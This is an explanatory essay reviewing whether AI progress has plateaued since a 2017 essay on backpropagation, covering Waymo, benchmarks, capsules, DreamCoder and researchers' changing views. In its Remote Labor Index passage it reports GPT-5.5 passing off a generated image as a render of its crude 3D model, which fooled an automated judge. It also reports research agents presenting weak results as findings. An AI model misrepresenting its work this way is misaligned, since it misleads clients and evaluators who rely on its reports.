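In Waymo's own, larger comparison, its cars had injury-causing crashes at a rate 82% below that of human drivers. The cars had driven about 270 million miles without a driver by the company's September update (Waymo, 2026).

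Waymo's cars drive on easier roads than the average driver does. Half of their crashes in the insurance institute's data were on streets with speed limits below 25 miles an hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). The cars in the study didn't use freeways. They also drove nearly half their miles empty, so there were fewer people on board to get hurt. In Austin, where the sample was small, they did slightly worse than human drivers. Waymo also maps its streets in advance, which Quartz (2026) mentions as a limitation.

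That last point matters most for Somers's complaint, which was about conditions a car has never seen, such as a truck jackknifing in front of it. Tens of millions of miles of city traffic contain plenty of surprises, and a car that froze or swerved at each one could not have this record. The record is much weaker evidence of how the cars would drive in a town that nobody has mapped. It also doesn't isolate what backpropagation can do, since the cars rely on radar and laser sensors as well as trained networks. Ride numbers are an even weaker measure of ability, because they also depend on the price of a ride and where regulators allow the service.

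### Lawyers and other paid work

Somers's friend Eyal Dechter, who was defending a dissertation in cognitive science, thought it incredible that people feared computers would take their jobs. He said computers couldn't replace lawyers "because lawyers read and talk to people", and added, "It's not like we're close. We're so far."

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that the comparison group included many people who were retaking the exam after failing it. Compared with first-time takers, GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Those scores are still high enough to refute the essay's "so far" as a remark about reading. They don't show that GPT-4 could have done a lawyer's job, most of which isn't answering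 exam questions. Counting the lawyers who have lost work wouldn't settle whether it could, because the law can prevent a capable system from being used. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give bans on AI legal advice as an example.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a broader test of paid work, the *Remote Labor Index*, from 240 freelance projects. Each includes a client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone; in another, a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The group keeps 230 of the projects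 private to limit leaks.

The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5%. The later scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and from Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2.

| Agent | Projects judged as good as a professional's | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Center for AI Safety |
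| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

That is a rise from 6 acceptable pieces of work to about 99 on 240 projects in 13 months. Some of it comes from a better setup. The Center for AI Safety now gives agents up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises drafts until they improve. The published scores don't separate these effects from the models' own improvement, but the setup seems unlikely to explain a sixteenfold rise. If progress had plateaued, as the essay can be read to forecast, scores like these should have been flattening.

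Human judges make the index expensive, so the center tried an automated judge. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people. In one project, GPT-5.5 had delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture from an image generator, falsely presented as a view of the model. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch the mismatch.

The center also found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some work in minutes that takes a person hours, but they could not transcribe music. The index does not test what Dechter had in mind, because Mazeika's group excluded projects that required dealing with other people. Even a perfect score would not show whether a machine could talk to a client.

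### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a pattern in the unevenness, a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified results and how well it does on open-ended ones. The training methods of the last few years make this plausible, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the attempts.

Their main evidence is an experiment that all three helped to run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the open web. The people who had spent months on the original papers then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

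The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to those the human researchers had taken, then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent. Automated reviewers criticised successive drafts and never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

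Two papers make a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written what they were reading. The group released material from the experiment so that others could judge, and it got similar failures when it repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol. A more serious limitation is how fast the models change. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a fifth of what Fable 5.2 scored a few months later. These results also complicate the idea of a chasm, because scores on the index have risen very fast even though it includes work, such as advertisements, whose quality no program can check. The chasm may be real for research but narrower for commissioned work, where the client has at least written down what they want.

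Few kinds of work are easier to check than mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model behind Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, or write it out so that a computer can check every step. In the same round of testing, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has been known since the 1990s, so the model may well have read about it in training, and its achievement was the translation. The black-hole problems were still open, so the model is less likely to have seen their solutions. Both results come from a company describing its own product, and a success rate can't be calculated from a list of successes. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with any version of the plateau reading in which networks trained by backpropagation were stuck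 at shallow pattern matching. They are weaker evidence against the view of Kapoor and his colleagues, who expect rapid progress to continue anyway. A model can discover a mistake in a formal proof because the proof won't check, whereas the research agents had only their reviewers' complaints to alert them to mistakes.

### Forty million hot dogs and one child

The essay's most interesting complaint was about sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given skill. Somers wrote that a deep-learning system might need 40 million pictures of hot dogs to recognise one, whereas Dechter's two-year-old daughter, Susannah, needed to see a hot dog only once.

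The 40 million was an exaggeration even then. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest learned 1,000 categories from about 1.2 million pictures, or roughly 1,200 each. But 1,200 is still far more than one, so the contrast was fair for a network that starts with random weights.

Today people rarely start there. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained a network called CLIP to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP could then sort photographs into the contest's 1,000 categories from the category names alone, as accurately as a well-known earlier network trained on all the labelled examples. Similarly, a language model can do a new task when the user puts a few worked examples in the prompt. The model continues the pattern with no change to its weights, which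 researchers call few-shot learning.

Geoffrey Hinton compared human learning with that of large language models at an October 2023 panel recorded by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), the MIT center where Somers had watched Dechter's talk. Hinton said that people who thought the brain far more efficient had been comparing what an MIT undergraduate learns from a little data with what an untrained network learns from it. If the undergraduate and a large language model are both given a new task, he said, there is "not nearly so much difference". His explanation was that people bring rich prior expectations to a new problem, and that nothing stops a digital system from having them too.

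The obvious reply is that the model needed a huge amount of text to form its prior expectations. By the estimate in Somers's 2025 article, GPT-4 was trained on trillions of words, about a million times the few million that children need to become fluent.

Defenders of the models can say that evolution did much of the child's training in advance. Babies seem to be born expecting a world made of objects, so when a parent says "banana" they connect the word with the whole yellow thing and not with its tip. Children also see, touch and drop what they are learning about, and a count of the words they hear leaves that experience out. And models get much more than fluency from their trillions of words, because they can also write software and discuss tax law in twelve languages, which no child can do.

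*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), by Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, describes a contest in which researchers trained language models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter by the early teens. On the contest's mix of language tests, the best entries beat models trained on trillions of words. So a network can learn grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but it may need vastly more to acquire the broad knowledge that makes few-shot learning work. If so, Hinton's comparison holds only after that additional training.

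The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Hinton was talking about how much data a trained network needs to learn a new task, which has fallen enormously since 2017. The word counts measure how much data the learner needs before that point, and children still need far less. Somers's hot dog example conflated the two, because Susannah had two years of visual experience before she first saw a hot dog and the network had none.

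Newer tests try to measure directly how much effort a system needs to learn a new task. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in 2026, puts agents into unfamiliar interactive environments and scores how efficiently they learn to deal with them. Claude Opus 5 easily led it at its release, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. That result ranks the models but doesn't show how they compare with Susannah, since a model could lead the others and still learn much more slowly than a person.

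Few-shot learning also has a limit that more examples in the prompt don't remove. Brenden Lake, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, pointed out to Somers that a model's weights are frozen once training ends. If a user mentions having a toddler and studying French, the system saves this as a line of text and adds it to the start of later conversations. A brain instead changes its connections, and keeps changing them during sleep. Of all the essay's complaints, this one still gives the new-ideas reading the most support. Backpropagation can change the weights of a finished model, but by Lake's account nobody had made it do so continuously, from one conversation to the next, the way a child learns.

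## What became of the rival ideas and the people quoted

Somers thought the next big idea probably didn't work yet, just as backpropagation hadn't worked in the 1980s. In his MIT Technology Review essay nine years ago, he described two candidates, Hinton's capsules and an algorithm from Eyal Dechter's dissertation.

### Capsules

Hinton told Somers that the capsule theory "just has to be right" and that its failure to work was "a temporary annoyance". Within weeks, *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) described a working network built from capsules. Sara Sabour was the junior engineer Hinton had praised to Somers. She is Iranian, and Google hired her in Toronto after the United States refused her a visa.

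A capsule is a small group of units whose outputs together form a vector, or arrow, whereas an ordinary unit outputs a single number. The arrow's length gives the probability that some object or part is in the picture, and the direction encodes its pose, which includes position, size and tilt. Ordinary image networks handle sideways movement well, but they need more detectors or more examples to handle new angles. A capsule network instead learns how the pose of a part relates to the pose of the whole, so that a nose at one tilt implies a face at a matching tilt.

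Each capsule predicts the pose of every capsule it might belong to in the layer above. It first splits its output equally among these possible parents, then sends more to those whose actual output agrees with its prediction. Suppose there are two possible parents, and the agreement (the scalar product of the prediction and the parent's output) is 0.8 for one and −0.2 for the other. The first parent's share rises from 50% to 73%, and to 88% after another round with the same agreement. Parts that imply the same face therefore reinforce one another.

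On a standard set of handwritten digits, the capsule network got 0.25% wrong, compared with 0.39% for a conventional network with about four times as many weights. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the error rates were 5.2% for the capsule network and 8.1% for the conventional one. Sabour's group also trained networks only on digits that had been moved around, then tested them on digits that had been slightly rotated and stretched. The capsule network got 79% right and the conventional one 66%, which is good evidence for the idea about viewpoints.

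Capsule networks did less well on small colour photographs. Seven working together got 10.6% wrong, about the same as conventional networks when they were first tried on those pictures. Sabour's group blamed the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network tries to account for everything in the image. Hinton was still confident that November. He told the New York Times, "History is going to repeat itself," and then added, "I think," in an interview quoted in the University of Toronto's *With latest AI research, U of T's Geoffrey Hinton aims to improve* (2017).

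By 2023, capsule networks had not repeated the success of conventional neural networks. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best capsule network had reached 60% accuracy on the 1,000-category photograph test, roughly the level of the network that started the boom in 2012. The best conventional networks and transformers had reached about 90%.

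Mitterreiter's group trained 121 different designs to find out why. Capsules were supposed to assemble themselves into a tree of parts and wholes that changed with each picture, but the routes between them hardly changed. In a typical network with 16 capsules in each of its first four layers, only about six in the fourth layer were still active after training. The error signal had become too weak on its way back through the network to train the rest.

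Another explanation is that capsules didn't suit the available machines. *Learning with Capsules*, a 2022 survey, describes a capsule network that needed about a quarter of the arithmetic of a conventional one and a sixteenth of the weights. It still ran much more slowly and ran out of memory sooner, because the standard software and chips were better at other kinds of calculation. Better tools might have let people try many more versions. But they might not have fixed the problem that Mitterreiter's group found, since the trees failed to form even on small pictures of digits.

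Capsules relied on backpropagation and were never an alternative to it. Sabour's group trained theirs with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, using gradients from backpropagation. The routing only determined where signals went while the network processed an image. Hinton's own work on capsules soon moved closer to the mainstream. In an interview published by Synced (2021), he said the project had switched to learning without labels and to a type of transformer.

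### Exploration–compression

Dechter's idea was more radical. He thought of a task such as making a soufflé as a complex program. People learn it by combining steps they already know, such as whipping egg whites, rather than as a list of tiny muscle movements. In *Using the Language of Thought* (2018), Dechter developed an algorithm to build up such steps automatically.

The algorithm starts with a few basic operations and a set of tasks. In the exploration step, it generates thousands of short programs, most probable first, and checks whether any solves a task. In the compression step, it finds code that recurs in the solutions and adds the most useful pieces to its library. It then explores again. Each piece in the library now counts as a single operation, so the algorithm can find programs that were previously too long to find.

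The algorithm adds a piece to the library only if that makes the library and the solutions shorter in total. In a simplified example, a six-symbol piece that appears in ten solutions takes 60 symbols if it is written out each time, but 16 if it is stored once and referred to by a one-symbol name. If the piece appeared in only one solution, storing it would take seven symbols instead of six, so the algorithm would leave it out.

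New library entries can greatly reduce the search. Ten basic operations can form 10¹² sequences of 12 steps. If ten new library entries shorten the solution to four steps, there are only 20⁴, or 160,000, sequences to try.

In one of Dechter's experiments, an ordinary search through 150,000 programs solved 3% of the tasks. His algorithm solved most of them, and came closer to 100% when it could examine more programs in each round. It also learned a rule for forming English plurals from words that toddlers know. But when the tasks were all the true-or-false functions of up to three inputs, most runs stalled after solving about half of them, apparently because the early solutions had filled the library with the wrong pieces.

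The best-known successor is *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), from a group that included Dechter's adviser, Joshua Tenenbaum. *DreamCoder* kept the growing library and added a neural network that suggests which pieces to try. Between rounds of problem-solving, the network trains on old solutions and on "dreams", problems that the system makes up from its own library. This gives it plenty of practice even with only 100 or 200 real tasks.

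DreamCoder solved 3.7% of a set of text-editing problems before learning and 79.6% afterwards. It beat exploration–compression in every domain where Ellis's group compared them. It also learned to sort a list with a program of five library calls. The same program needed 32 calls when written in the original operations, and the group estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. DreamCoder also worked out the basics of vector algebra from numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, then learned 93% of those laws and identities.

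These results support Dechter's claim that a machine can get better at learning by building on what it has learned. But they come from narrow domains with clear tests of success, and DreamCoder's strongest version depended on a neural network, the technique this rival approach might have replaced.

Researchers have continued to use DreamCoder's approach of building a library of reusable pieces. *VeriBase* (2026) describes an earlier system, LILO, that uses a language model to write programs and a DreamCoder-style method to compress them. Other projects collect proven lemmas, small mathematical results that a prover can reuse, and *VeriBase* itself builds libraries of theorems for checking software. Psychologists use the approach too. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that it partly accounts for how people reuse ideas, though the models needed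 extra assumptions, such as a preference for easy movements, to match what people did.

Some of the newer systems may not be learning libraries in any useful sense. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two that rely on language models and found that neither directly reused the tools it had stored. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) looked more closely at one of them, LEGO-Prover, and called for comparisons in which the system without a library gets the same amount of computing, because an improvement may otherwise come simply from more attempts. The criticism doesn't apply to DreamCoder, which did worse when Ellis's group stopped it from adding to its library.

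Tenenbaum told Somers that success "might take another couple decades", so it would be unfair to call the idea a failure after nine years. It is a small, active line of research that hasn't produced a rival to the leading models. Somers's advice to look for ideas that don't work yet also had a selection problem. Most such ideas never work, and people remember the exceptions, such as backpropagation, which took over after decades of not working well.

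### Has anything replaced backpropagation?

No leading model in 2026 is known to learn without backpropagation. Hinton himself has looked for a substitute, and in December 2022 he proposed the forward-forward algorithm. It gives each layer its own target and shows the network real and fake data in turn, so no error signal has to travel back through the layers. He reported that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as well on several toy problems. He thought it unlikely to replace backpropagation where electrical power isn't a constraint.

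At the 2023 panel recorded by CBMM, Hinton described another idea that had yet to be adopted, "fast weights". These would change temporarily in response to whatever the network is processing, which might help with Brenden Lake's complaint about frozen weights. Graphics chips are poorly suited to this because they are efficient partly by applying the same weights to many examples at once, whereas fast weights would differ for each example. Hinton thought people might eventually use them on different machines.

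### How Hinton and Somers changed their minds

Two weeks before the essay came out, Hinton sounded more pessimistic about backpropagation than Somers did. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he told Axios, as quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017). He said the future depended on "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I have said". Other scientists at the conference he was attending disagreed and expected backpropagation to keep a central role.

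By October 2020, Hinton believed that deep learning would be able to do everything. In the MIT Technology Review interview *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), he said this would require "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs" and a massive increase in scale. He gave the transformer as an example of a breakthrough. GPT-3, then considered very large, had 175 billion weights, while Hinton said the brain had about 100 trillion connections.

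This was only a partial reversal. Hinton still wanted new ideas, but he now expected them to extend deep learning. The transformer had already been published when he told Axios that the field should start again, so he had apparently not yet seen how much it would matter. If the person with perhaps the best view of the field could miss its importance, the absence of an obvious successor in 2017 was poor evidence that a plateau was coming.

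A bigger change came at the 2023 panel. In 2017 Hinton had looked to biology for the next advance. Now he said that for 50 years he had thought making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but "I no longer really believe that." He had come to think digital networks might be a better form of intelligence, because many identical copies can run at once and they pack more knowledge into fewer connections. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a neuroscientist by training, largely agreed. He thought planning, memory and factual accuracy still needed work and that neuroscience might help with some of it, but he said its influence had perhaps peaked.

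Somers changed his mind through his day job. In *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking*, published in the New Yorker in November 2025, he admitted that he had taken comfort in the idea that AI had little to do with real intelligence, and had even celebrated its failures, "rooting for the home team". Then he began using it for programming because he was afraid of falling behind. He disclosed that his employer, a trading firm, has investments in and partnerships with AI companies.

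Somers's earlier doubts came partly from Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that most AI research had little to do with thinking. In 2025, Somers still didn't believe that ChatGPT had an inner life, but he wrote that it seemed to know what it was talking about. He also went back to Jon Cohen, the Princeton psychologist he had quoted in 2017, who now suggested that the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, is "to a first approximation" a deep-learning mechanism.

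In November 2025, Somers thought AI progress was flattening and wanted a scepticism between dismissing AI and believing everything its makers predicted. He had good grounds, because OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved for years. A few months later, the company's pretraining losses began to fall much faster.

Somers deserves some credit for candour in publicly giving up his position, and the financial tie he disclosed is a reason for caution but doesn't make his experience false. He and Hinton both changed their minds largely because of what the models could do, so anyone who has already counted the models' performance as evidence shouldn't count it again because it persuaded them. Hinton's confidence isn't much of a guide by itself. He was sure about backpropagation for decades and turned out to be right, but he was just as sure about capsules, which haven't had the same success. Somers's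 change of mind also bears mainly on whether the systems understand anything, which is a different question from whether they will keep improving.

### A forecast with dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, made predictions that are easier to score. On 1 January 2018, three months after the essay, he published a list called *My Dated Predictions* and promised to review it every year. Two of his predictions are close to Somers's forecast.

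Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories saying that the era of deep learning was over. He later counted this as correct, citing coverage in The Economist that treated deep learning as oversold. His prediction was about press coverage, and although the stories did appear, the era of deep learning didn't end.

He also predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that it would be something people were already working on. In his January 2024 review, he decided it had arrived in 2023 in the form of ChatGPT and other large language models, and noted that the key paper, on the transformer, dated from 2017.

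Brooks's timing was impressive, and he was right that the idea already existed. But he predicted the next big thing "beyond" deep learning, and large language models are the next big thing within it, so his prediction passes only the looser of the two tests for a new idea. His forecast had dates, but it was still ambiguous in the same way as Somers's.

### The doubters now

Some experts still expect the present approach to run into limits. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). LeCun has argued for years that predicting text won't produce human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn from the physical world. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed networks that predict what will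 happen next in an abstract form instead of predicting every pixel.

The slow progress on physical common sense gives LeCun's argument some support. He objects to what the leading companies train their networks to predict, but his proposed networks would also learn by backpropagation. If he turns out to be right, the looser form of the new-ideas reading will look better, and backpropagation will still be in use after another change of design.

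Stanford's AI100 project, which periodically asks a panel of researchers to assess the field, also discussed the limits to scaling in its November 2026 report. Such limits could matter a great deal for cost and data supply. They would be less damaging now than in 2020, because so much recent progress has come from training after pretraining.

Rivals to backpropagation may also have done badly because few people work on them. Hinton complained to Somers that most conferences consisted of "minor variations", when researchers should be asking what their methods did poorly. Lu and colleagues' study of 7.2 million papers, published in October 2026, partly supports him. It found that research concentrates on ideas that have already succeeded.

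The failure of alternatives is hard to interpret when thousands of people refine one method and only a handful work on another. The popular method will usually look better, and chips and software designed for it, like those that slowed capsules down, widen the gap. But its popularity doesn't show that it is near its limit. Researchers may also be working on backpropagation because it keeps producing results, and a count of papers can't be used to determine whether that or fashion is the reason.
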